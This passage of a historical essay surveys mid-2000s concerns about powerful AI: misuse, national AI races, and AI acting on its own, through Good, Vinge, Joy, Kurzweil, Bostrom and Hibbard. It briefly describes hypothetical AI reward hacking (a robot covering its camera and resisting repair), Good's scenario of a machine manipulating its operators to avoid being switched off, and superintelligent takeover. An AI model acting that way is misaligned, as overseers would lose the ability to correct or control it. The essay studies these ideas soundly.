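# Early worries about powerful AI in the mid-2000s: misuse, national competition and AI acting on its own

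## AI in 2005 and the ideas a newcomer would have met

In the mid-2000s artificial intelligence was weak, and few people thought about machines more capable than humans. Those who did were philosophers, programmers and futurists, and they had three main worries. People might deliberately use such machines for bad ends. States might race or fight to have them first, and do harm through haste and fear. And the machines might do harm that no person intended, because of the goals they pursued.

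The three worries are misuse, national competition and AI acting on its own. They differ in whether a person, a rivalry between states or the machine itself causes the harm. The cause matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Keeping a powerful system away from terrorists does not help if its well-meaning owner has given it the wrong goal, nor would perfect obedience stop an owner from using it to kill people. A single disaster can still have several causes, as when rivalry makes states hurry to build a machine that then does the harm. This happens in the 1966 novel *Colossus*, which Muehlhauser (2012) lists in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. In the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself until it controls the planet.

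The third worry was that an AI would turn its own abilities to harmful or pointless ends. This can loosely be called "self-misuse", though the term was never standard and can be read in two quite different ways.

On one reading, an AI harms others in pursuit of a goal. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) discussed this in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They worried that a very capable AI might have other uses for the energy and materials people need to survive. If it harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose unrelated to people, people would probably die, even if the AI felt nothing like hatred. They dismissed as science fiction the idea of a robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status.

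On the other reading, an AI corrupts its own reward. Many learning programs receive a number, the reward, which their designers intend to measure how well the program does its task. A program with access to the source of that number may be able to raise it directly and neglect the task. For example, a cleaning robot that receives reward whenever its camera detects no dirt can either clean the room or cover the camera. Researchers call this wireheading, after the image of a wire running into the brain's pleasure centre. In the simplest case, people lose only a useful robot. The two readings overlap, however, if people would repair or switch off such a machine, because it could then protect its reward only by stopping them.

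A few other terms recur in the texts of the period. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Shane Legg suggested the phrase to his colleague, the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a book title. Many writers still said "strong AI", in contrast to "narrow" AI, which equals people only at specific tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts. He deliberately left open how anyone might build one. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom also popularized the term existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. That definition would exclude a war that killed a billion people but let the survivors rebuild,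 though it might include a worldwide tyranny that could never end.

### What AI could do

On August 1, 2005, the US standards agency, NIST (2005), published the results of its machine translation test. Each system translated 100 news articles from Arabic into English, 100 from Chinese, or both. The agency scored the output from 0 to 1 with BLEU, a measure based on how many sequences of words a machine's translation shares with translations by people. Google's system came first in both languages, with 0.513 for Arabic and 0.353 for Chinese. Systran, an established translation company, scored 0.108 and 0.147.

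Och (2005), in *The machines do the translating*, described Google's method. Many commercial companies relied on large sets of translation rules written by hand. Google's researchers instead gave their system many documents and their translations, and it learned a statistical model from the pairs. A BLEU score of 0.5 does not mean that half the sentences were right. NIST also warned that no single measure captured every aspect of quality and that the test did not show how well a system would do in practical use. Even so, the measure alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost five to one on the Arabic articles.

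Chess machines were further along. In June 2005 Hydra, a cluster of 64 computers in Abu Dhabi, played six games against Michael Adams, the seventh-ranked player in the world, and won by 5.5 points to 0.5. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) also described a game from the same week that shows how little such programs took into account beyond the board. Rustam Kasimdzhanov, the champion of Uzbekistan, was playing a version of the commercial program Fritz. He had less than three minutes left, and the program had 35. He kept offering to repeat the position, and the program did so, which gave him a draw. A human opponent would probably have played on to win on time; perhaps nobody had programmed Fritz to do so.

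In October of that year, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This was the most ambitious of the year's results, because driving is an everyday task done in messy surroundings. Each of these systems did only one thing, though. Hydra played chess and Google's system translated text, but no laboratory had a working design for a machine that could learn both skills as a person can.

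Most researchers preferred not to talk about such a machine. The founders of the field had expected quick success in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project raised similar hopes and never met its goals. By the 1990s, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, AI researchers had a reputation for vain promises, and they avoided the words "human level" for fear of being called wild-eyed dreamers. They turned to specific problems on which they could show verifiable results. This was sensible, because funders could check a translation score but had no way to check a promise about thinking machines. It also meant that the people best placed to judge whether dangerous machines were possible rarely discussed the question in public.

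Optimism about AI was beginning to return. In October 2005, pharos (2005), in *Re: Any progress towards AI at all?*, shared a *New York Times* report on the desert race with an internet mailing list. Its reporter described AI as a field that had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades. He recalled the "A.I. winter" that followed the collapse of funding in the mid-1980s, and found researchers now talking of a spring. He credited the change largely to a move from logic and hand-written rules to statistics, which had also succeeded in translation. A few senior people were willing to discuss the larger aim. "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", a 2005 article by Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed judging machines by how many of people's paid jobs they could do. Others thought the whole enterprise hopeless, including the computer scientist Peter Kassan,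 who called the quest for artificial intelligence futile in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an essay in the August 2006 issue of *Skeptic* magazine.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Some people worried about AI even though it was limited, mainly because of a forty-year-old argument that did not depend on what machines could do at the time.

The worry about AI acting on its own dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

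The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, supplied the mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
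3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn. The process would repeat, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition. The fourth needs more support, because a machine that designs better than people do cannot necessarily design something better than itself. The usual defence is that people managed to design a machine more able than themselves, so a more able designer should manage at least as much. Good's premises also do not settle how fast the improvements would come. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten redesigns take less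 than two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, ten redesigns take 1,023 years.

Yudkowsky and colleagues later described the same two opposing pressures, better designers and diminishing returns. They conceded that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate but thought it would be high, for two reasons. First, if software is what holds AI back, there may be enough hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. Second, humans are probably not near the upper limit of intelligence, since they are merely the first species on Earth able to build a technological civilisation. Both are reasons to take a sudden explosion seriously, but in 2005 nobody had measured the rate.

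Good opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that looks better now than it did in 2005. But his claim about the last invention held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had already written in 1959, as Muehlhauser records, that the important thing was to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why a power switch would not be enough. A machine that people relied on for advice could recommend who should operate it, recommend paying those operators well, later replace them with robots, and turn the public against anyone who objected. He concluded that people would have to watch the motivation of the machines, as they do with politicians.

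The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that a machine of this kind would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also quoted Good's forecast that, more likely than not, someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 2005 that forecast had failed. The failure counts against Good's timing but not against the argument, which concerns what would follow if such a machine existed.

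The link to national rivalry is nearly as old. In 1966 the British writer Maxwell Cade, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, argued that a country led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the others. Governments would then have to choose between handing control to machines and submitting to a country that had already done so. Cade expected governments' fear of one another to lead to a single supreme authority over the whole Earth, even if no machine was malicious.

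### Where a student could meet these ideas

Good had asked in 1970 for an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but this did not happen. A student who became curious in 2005 would have found a best-selling book, some mailing lists and two very small organisations.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. "Singularity" was the period's word for a time when technology changes so fast that human life becomes unrecognisable, and Good's intelligence explosion was one way to get there. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning it could pass for a human in written conversation, and he dated the Singularity to 2045. He was an optimist, though he gave a chapter to the dangers. Established scientists tended to distance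 themselves from such ideas. The astronomer Martin Rees, as Burden notes, placed Kurzweil and Vinge "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture.

Most of the detailed argument took place by email. The extropians list, for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, had started in 1991, and Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had all argued there. SL4 was a smaller list for the most radical ideas about the future. *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) announced the new standard introduction to his work in June 2006, and went to SL4 and seven other lists, including one on AGI and one for the World Transhumanist Association. Subscribers to those lists could have received much of the field's new work by email. That work was still at an early stage. In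 the October 2005 thread about progress in AI, Yudkowsky wrote that his research was "just getting started", and that most of the problems that interested him had no solution in existing formal frameworks even with unlimited computing power.

Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It originally aimed to build advanced AI safely, and later turned from hastening such AI to studying its dangers. Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI, meaning an AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for people. The institute had little money, and a $100,000 gift from the investor Peter Thiel in February 2006 was a turning point. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including AI. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, and Sandberg (2024) wrote what he called its epitaph, *Future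 of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

On May 13, 2006, the Singularity Institute and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program held the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event in a Stanford auditorium. Yudkowsky (2006) posted the press release to SL4 as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Kurzweil gave the keynote. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the desert race, was to discuss how AI compared with human skills. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, was to ask how likely it was that machines would eclipse people within a few decades, and Yudkowsky was to ask how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Todd Davies of Stanford said in the release that some people wanted to hasten the Singularity, while others thought it unlikely or even dangerous.

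Three days before the summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted a public movement like those for the environment and consumer safety, and treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear, chemical and biological ones. His complaint fits the wider scene, where the people who took powerful AI seriously were mostly technologists and tended to look for an answer in the design of the machine.

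### Why nanotechnology and engineered disease stood beside AI

A newcomer reading about AI in almost any of these texts would also have read about diseases that someone might engineer and about molecular nanotechnology, meaning hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and may copy themselves.

For nanotechnology, part of the explanation is social. The Singularity Institute grew out of a May 2000 gathering hosted by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Foresight's Christine Peterson became an adviser to the Singularity Institute, and she and Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of molecular nanotechnology, both spoke at the Stanford summit. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* shows Drexler's talk on "productive nanosystems" on the same programme as Bostrom's on AI and existential risks.

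The dangers were also similar in that each involved something that could copy itself. Viruses already do this, and a self-copying nanomachine or an AI program with access to a network would too. A small group could therefore start something very large that nobody could easily stop, whereas a nuclear bomb explodes once and takes rare materials and large plants to build. The programmer Bill Joy had made this point famous in a 2000 essay in *Wired* on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Engineered disease was the least speculative of the three dangers, because dangerous viruses already existed.

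For the arguments about AI, the most important point was that each technology affected the risks from the others. A superintelligent machine might quickly invent nanotechnology or a new virus, but it might also be the best defence against both. According to the press release, Bostrom's question for the summit was whether superintelligence would help to reduce existential risks such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar but stronger argument in 1988. He accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but argued that people had little choice but to build them, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would come sooner or later, and a more capable civilisation would have a better chance of surviving it. Anyone who wanted to slow AI down therefore had to explain what would protect people from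 the other dangers in the meantime.

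## 2000 to 2006: the fear that people would misuse powerful technology

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered the same dangers as Moravec and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In his 20,000-word essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, he argued that people should leave some technologies undeveloped because too many individuals could use them to do great harm. Markoff (2000) pointed out in the *New York Times* that such warnings usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was harder to ignore because he was one of the computer industry's best-known engineers.

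Joy's alarm began in September 1998, when he met Kurzweil, an optimist about technology, in a bar at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil gave him the manuscript of his next book, which forecast machines more intelligent than people. Joy asked friends in science and technology whether the forecasts were credible, and was dismayed to learn how close the technologies seemed to be.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

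His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The old weapons of mass destruction needed rare materials, large plants or knowledge that few people had. Governments could therefore control them to some degree.
2. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics depend mostly on knowledge, which anyone can copy. Small groups and even individuals will be able to do harm that once took a state.
3. An engineered virus, a nanomachine or a robot could make more of itself, so the damage could grow far beyond the original act.
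4. No defence will stop every attack and every accident.
5. People should therefore stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

In a short talk in October 1999, *technology and humanity reach crossroads*, Joy gave uranium processing as an example of the large-scale work that had made older weapons controllable. The essay's phrase for the new danger was "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Dixon (2000) quoted it in a newspaper profile of Joy, in *Manifest Technology*.

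The claim that knowledge would be enough had the least support. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy conceded to Walker that biologists still had to do laboratory experiments. He said they hoped to design organisms on computers, and that the barrier to entry would then fall until it disappeared. This was a forecast, and the record up to 2000 showed how much practical skill still mattered. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993, they infected nobody because they had used a harmless vaccine strain.

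Self-copying is easier to analyse, and Kurzweil later did the arithmetic in *The Singularity Is Near*. He supposed that a nanomachine contains about a million carbon atoms and all life on Earth about 10^45. Using up that carbon would take 10^39 copies, or about 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, this comes to roughly three and a half hours. Kurzweil thought the real process would take weeks, because tiny machines travel slowly. But an attacker could first let a few machines spread unnoticed around the world and then start them all copying. The copying would take about 90 minutes.

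The calculation shows that the size of the first release matters little if something doubles without limit, but not that anything would double that way. Some bacteria can double in about twenty minutes, yet they have not consumed the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Joy's argument does not depend on the extreme case, however, since an engineered disease could kill many millions of people before dying out.

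Joy told Walker that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender would need something like a perfect immune system that could handle unknown viruses as well as known ones. He thought this was impossible. His standard is probably too strict, because public health services can contain an outbreak without preventing every infection, but it is reasonable for a disease that spreads widely before anyone falls ill.

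Joy called his remedy relinquishment. He cited the US government's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, and he wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics so that others could verify that they were keeping to the limits. The precedent also weakens his case, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them. The United States also lost little of value by giving up germ weapons, whereas giving up genetic research would mean losing cures. Dixon thought Joy offered few practical measures beyond the proposal, and Joy told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

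Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, doubted the danger. He told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually by insisting that the next generation of it was really different. This is a fair reason to be suspicious at first, but it does not answer Joy, who had named a specific difference that people could examine, the technology's ability to copy itself.

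Joy told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac from a James Bond film than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. His argument therefore covers accidents as well as misuse, which makes it stronger, because far more people make mistakes than want to kill millions.

AI only partly fitted the argument. People could copy a program because it is information, but they would also need computers to run it, and nobody in 2000 knew how many. Joy's main worry about robotics was that superintelligent machines might compete with people for resources, which is a case of AI acting on its own. His examples of misuse mostly involved diseases and nanomachines, as did those of most people who debated misuse in the next few years.

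### How the risk grows with the number of people

A simple calculation shows why Joy cared so much about how many people could do harm. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not his. Suppose that N people are able to cause a disaster, and that each has the same small chance p of causing one in a given year, on purpose or by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

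If p is one in a million and a hundred people have the ability, the chance of a disaster that year is about 0.01%. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%, although no individual has become more dangerous. The table also includes defences that stop some attempts.

| People able to cause a disaster | Attempts that defences stop | Chance in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
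| 100 | None | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

Even with a defence that stops 99 attempts in 100, a disaster that was probable within a year would still be probable within a century. Joy was wrong that a defence has to be perfect, but it would have to be very good.

The formula also assumes that people act independently, but they join the same movements, read the same news and fail for the same technical reasons. If the million people belonged to groups of ten whose members always acted together, the yearly chance of an attack would fall from 63% to about 10%. If either everyone acted or nobody did, it would fall to one in a million, but a million attacks would then come at once.

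The assumption that everyone is equally able to cause a disaster matters less than it seems to. If 1,000 of the million people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one and the rest have none, the overall chance is still 63%, because when individual chances are small, the total depends almost entirely on their sum. But if the people with the skill are the least likely to misuse it, as may be true of scientists with careers and families, the average chance would be much lower than a guess based on the general population.

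Nobody knew that average, and experience could not reveal it. Watching 10,000 specialists for thirty years gives 300,000 person-years of observation. If each specialist had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster, those thirty years would most likely pass without one, just as they would if the chance were one in a billion. The absence of a catastrophe by 2000 was therefore weak evidence about a world in which a million people had the ability, and equally weak support for Joy's argument.

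### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's premises but disagreed with him about what to give up. In *Promise + Peril* (2000), he wrote that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. Max More, the philosopher who had helped start the extropian movement, was much harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.

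Kurzweil argued that it was impractical to stop nanotechnology because it would result from a long trend towards smaller devices, and many projects with different aims were pushing it forward, so there was no single field to close. He raised a moral objection too, asking whether anyone would tell cancer patients that research on their treatment had stopped because someone might misuse it. He also argued that a broad ban would make people less safe, because responsible researchers would obey it and stop working on defences, leaving the deadly expertise to terrorists and others working in secret.

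In the invented example above, if a ban reduced the million capable people to 1,000, and each of those were ten times as dangerous as before, the yearly chance of disaster would fall from 63% to about 1%. A ban could therefore still be worthwhile even if it drove research underground. But open research would carry the same 1% risk if a defence stopped 99% of attempts. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether a ban that most people obeyed was more achievable than a defence that nearly always worked.

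By 2005 the two men's views had moved closer together. In the eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil reported that Joy had written to say he had never meant to call for abandoning whole fields. Joy wanted to limit the technologies that were too dangerous, for example by prohibiting nanomachines that copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this reasonable, with exceptions for space probes and for defensive nanomachines that might have to multiply as fast as the hostile ones. He called such narrow limits "fine-grained relinquishment". One version would make each nanomachine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that the operators could stop the copying. He conceded that this would guard against accidents better than against a determined attacker.

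He mainly recommended spending much more on defence. He had urged the US Congress to invest tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly in antiviral medicine at first. His best evidence was the response to SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that spread between countries in 2003. Scientists sequenced the SARS virus about a month after the global health alert, and health workers used a test based on the sequence, along with quarantine and face masks, to contain the disease.

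Kurzweil also pointed to computer viruses, which copy themselves. Programmers had kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers, in an almost unregulated industry where the relevant knowledge was open to all. The comparison is less reassuring for biological viruses, because a company can send out a software repair within hours, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture. Kurzweil saw this difference and blamed much of it on regulation, which he wanted to streamline. Some of it, though, comes from biology, because doctors can't reset a patient's body the way people can reinstall software.

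Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI to later end the threat from nanomachines. He thought AI itself was a still greater danger and treated it as a separate case. The controls he proposed for nanomachines relied on the machines being stupid, and an intelligent machine could get around them. He saw no purely technical strategy that would work. He hoped instead that AI would grow out of many competing products, each of which had to satisfy its customers, and would become so much a part of human bodies and societies that it shared human values. He admitted that this sounded vague. It was also a weak answer to the fear of misuse, since the people whose values an AI shared might be the ones planning to misuse it.

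### The 1918 flu genome

These principles faced a practical test within weeks of the book's publication. Government and university scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the US health department put its full genetic sequence in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in the *New York Times* on October 17, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) together called the decision "extremely foolish". Boing Boing (2005) reposted the passage the same day.

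They thought the sequence was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, for two reasons. A bomb-maker with a perfect design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone with the sequence could try to build the virus from scratch or, more easily, add its eight genes to an ordinary flu virus. A contagious and deadly virus might also kill tens of millions of people, whereas an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million.

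Supporters of publication answered that the sequence would help scientists everywhere detect and resist future pandemics, including the bird flu then spreading in Asia. Kurzweil and Joy proposed that journals publish particular findings, such as which mutation made the virus so deadly, and that laboratories share the full sequence only with scientists who had given suitable security assurances. They also called for international agreements on such publications and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

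The article narrowed the dispute over relinquishment to a question about particular pieces of information. It also seemed to conflict with what Kurzweil had just written about computer viruses, which credited open knowledge for the defenders' success. The two positions are consistent if openness helps most when defenders can act on information faster than attackers can. Defenders usually had that advantage in software in 2005, but much less so with influenza, for which a new vaccine took months. But the same delay was a reason to let as many laboratories as possible start early, and the article did not estimate how much the restrictions it proposed would slow them down.

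### How misuse ranked among the dangers

Two well-known books had meanwhile brought the subject to a wider public. Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003 and gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He shared Joy's concern about how many people could do harm, and imagined millions of people each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one irrational act or one mistake could kill everyone. Like Joy, he treated malice and accident alike, and he bet $1,000 that an act of "bioterror" or a "bioerror" would cause a million casualties by 2020.

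In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, used cost-benefit analysis to ask how much protection was worth buying against dangers that included asteroids, climate change and bioterrorism. He argued that a very small chance of an enormous loss can justify a large expense, and he was willing to accept some limits on scientific freedom and civil liberties for the sake of safety. The method gives clear results for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike, but it is much less useful against terrorism, for the same reason that p was so hard to estimate.

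Neither book was mainly about AI. The most explicit comparison between AI and the other dangers came from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He listed ways in which intelligent life from Earth could suddenly die out, roughly in order of how probable he thought them. The first six were:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the end of a computer simulation in which people might be living
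4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. an accident with nanotechnology.

Bostrom put deliberate misuse first because he thought a destructive nanomachine would be much easier to build than a worldwide defence against one. Like Joy, he noted that building such a machine would require no rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors could find. He put accidents lower because careful engineers could prevent most of them, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. The makers of a badly programmed superintelligence would have given it the wrong goal by mistake, so that risk belongs with AI acting on its own.

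Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no probabilities. The order is still good evidence of what a careful writer feared most at the time, and AI was not at the top. The list does not include deliberate misuse of AI as a separate cause of extinction. A person who controlled a superintelligence would usually have little reason to kill everyone and much more reason to rule them. Bostrom placed dangers of that sort elsewhere in the paper, among futures in which civilisation survives but realises only a narrow part of its potential. These dangers include a repressive world government, and a person who moves his mind into a computer, makes himself more and more intelligent and takes control.

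### Misuse by a ruling few

Joy and Kurzweil worried mostly about terrorists and careless individuals, and a natural response was to limit dangerous abilities to responsible people. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, worried about who those people would be. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) questioned Kurzweil's hope that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". He argued that "us" would mean the wealthy and powerful first, and the rest later if the powerful allowed it. By the same reasoning, he wrote, nuclear weapons would need no regulation, since the people who build and control them are also "us". He also noted that Kurzweil had just argued against publishing the flu genome while recommending a free market for AI, which Hibbard thought far more dangerous than a virus.

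Hibbard had set out his own view that July in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005). One of the coming threats it listed was that machines would rule the world, "for themselves or more likely for a human elite". He also submitted a version to a symposium on machine ethics that autumn, so the argument was meant for AI researchers as well as the mailing lists.

Hibbard began with the long movement towards equality: the end of slavery in most places, the replacement of monarchies by democracies, and public education and welfare. He thought it rested partly on people's social feelings and partly on their roughly equal intelligence. He used chess to defend the second claim. By 2005 computers could match the skills that set the champion Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but they were nowhere near matching the skills he shared with everyone, such as seeing,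 walking and talking. The differences in intelligence between people are therefore small compared with what machines might reach, and nobody is clever enough to dominate all the others by intelligence alone.

A superintelligent machine would end this rough equality, and its owners would benefit first. Hibbard gave several ways in which power could then gather in a few hands:

- A person can know about 200 others well. A machine that knew everyone, and understood how they affected one another, could predict and manipulate whole economies and elections.
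- Machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. This could make everyone rich, but only if society found a new way to distribute wealth.
- Intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

The point about soldiers is probably the most important. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, work and administer for them, and those people can refuse. An army may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general strike can bring down a government. If machines did all of this work, a ruler would lose nothing when people refused. The argument holds even if the machines have no bad goals, because their perfect obedience is what makes them useful to a tyrant.

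As a remedy, Hibbard proposed a public movement to make governments regulate the design of intelligent machines, a proposal he would repeat before the Stanford summit. The law would require machines to value the long-term well-being of all people, and above all of the least happy. Governments would pay for research so that lawful projects stayed ahead of unlawful ones, and treaties would extend the rules and the benefits to other countries. He and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply on a separate question, whether a machine could safely have human happiness as its goal.

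Hibbard rejected the outright ban he took Joy to want. He argued that the benefits would be very hard to resist, as Joy had acknowledged, and that advancing technology would make it easier to build superintelligent machines where no government could see. He added that regulated machines would be good at finding unlawful ones. He therefore thought it safest to develop the technology under regulation rather than wait for an outlaw to surprise everyone with it.

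He only partly addressed the difficulties with his proposal. A machine that could find every secret AI project could also watch everyone, so the government in charge of it would have the kind of power he feared. His safeguard was that the machine would have values that served everybody, but this assumes that someone already knows how to give a machine the right values. He also relied on the most technically advanced countries being democracies. Even if that remained true, the treaties would have to bind the other countries too.

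He also acknowledged that there might be too little time. If an intelligence explosion followed soon after machines first affected ordinary life, those who controlled the machines might control the world before the public had agreed on any rules. He hoped for a longer interval, because complex technologies usually run into delays and because a machine would have to learn about the human world by interacting with it, which would be slow and hard to hide. This was a reasonable guess in 2005, but it made his whole programme depend on the speed of the explosion, which Good had left open.

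### Open designs as a safeguard

By 2008 Hibbard had also argued, in *Open Source AI*, that people building superhuman machines should publish their designs for anyone to study, a remedy that seems directly opposed to Joy's. The futurist Jamais Cascio had made a similar case in 2004. In *Open the Future*, an essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that open knowledge would let millions of people look for flaws and help defend the world against accidents and "the inevitable depredations of a few". OpenAI's founders took up a version of this idea in 2015.

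Hibbard wanted AI designs to be open mainly because he feared corruption. He argued that most people cannot judge an AI design, so its designers and funders in effect act on behalf of humanity, much as elected officials act on behalf of voters. Those designers and funders might serve themselves instead, and the chance to control the world would be an extreme temptation. Voters guard against corrupt officials by insisting on seeing what they do, and he wanted the same for AI. He also thought that more readers would find more errors, including in any mathematical proof that a design was safe, since published proofs often contain mistakes. Finally, he expected openness to make the political debate more cooperative.

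Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people might use a published design to build a harmful AI. In the earlier formula, publishing increases N. But he argued that well-meaning and competent people, backed by democratic governments with far greater resources, would build better machines sooner, and that these would stop the harmful ones. This could work if a large advantage in resources gives reliable protection. Joy argued that, with the other technologies, it does not, because a single attacker with a virus may need to succeed only once.

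Critics could also point to nuclear and biological weapons, where secrecy had arguably served humanity well. Hibbard replied that secrecy would not protect people from AI in the same way, because its owners would gain from using it. The few people who control nuclear weapons have good reasons not to use them, since a nuclear war would destroy the wealth and authority that make them powerful. A selfish elite with a superintelligent AI could use it every day to become richer and stronger, and to prevent anyone else from building one.

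This is a good reply about elites, but it does nothing to reduce the danger from everyone else. Hibbard had also used the nuclear comparison himself in 2005, when he told Kurzweil that AI needed the same safeguards as other dangerous technologies. The positions are compatible, because a government could require designers to publish their work and still license the machines that people build from it. Such a licence would be easy to enforce if the machines needed rare and expensive computers, but almost impossible if they ran on ordinary ones.

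His remaining evidence came from his own career. In 1989 he had released an open-source program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, and none of his fears about releasing it openly came true. He called this evidence anecdotal, and nobody could have done much harm with the program.

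## 1993 to 2013: the fear that nations would race to build powerful AI

Hibbard's laws and treaties could work only if governments cared more about making the machines safe than about having them first. Governments had competed over AI once before, in the 1980s, when the machines were far too weak to be dangerous.

### The national programmes of the 1980s

At a conference in Tokyo in 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge and carry out many steps at once. Watkins explains in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* that the planners hoped the software would find out what a user wanted and then do it. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at ¥54.15 billion,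 or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

In the United States, this modest team came to look like a national threat. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, attributes much of this to Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher. Feigenbaum had advised the Japanese planners, and at the Tokyo conference he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Once home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. The US military had cut its funding for AI in the 1970s because researchers had promised too much, and Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the Japanese threat to win the money back. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, Feigenbaum argued that knowledge would soon matter more than raw materials. He said that Japan, which had few raw materials, would have to dominate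 the knowledge industry, and that America might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

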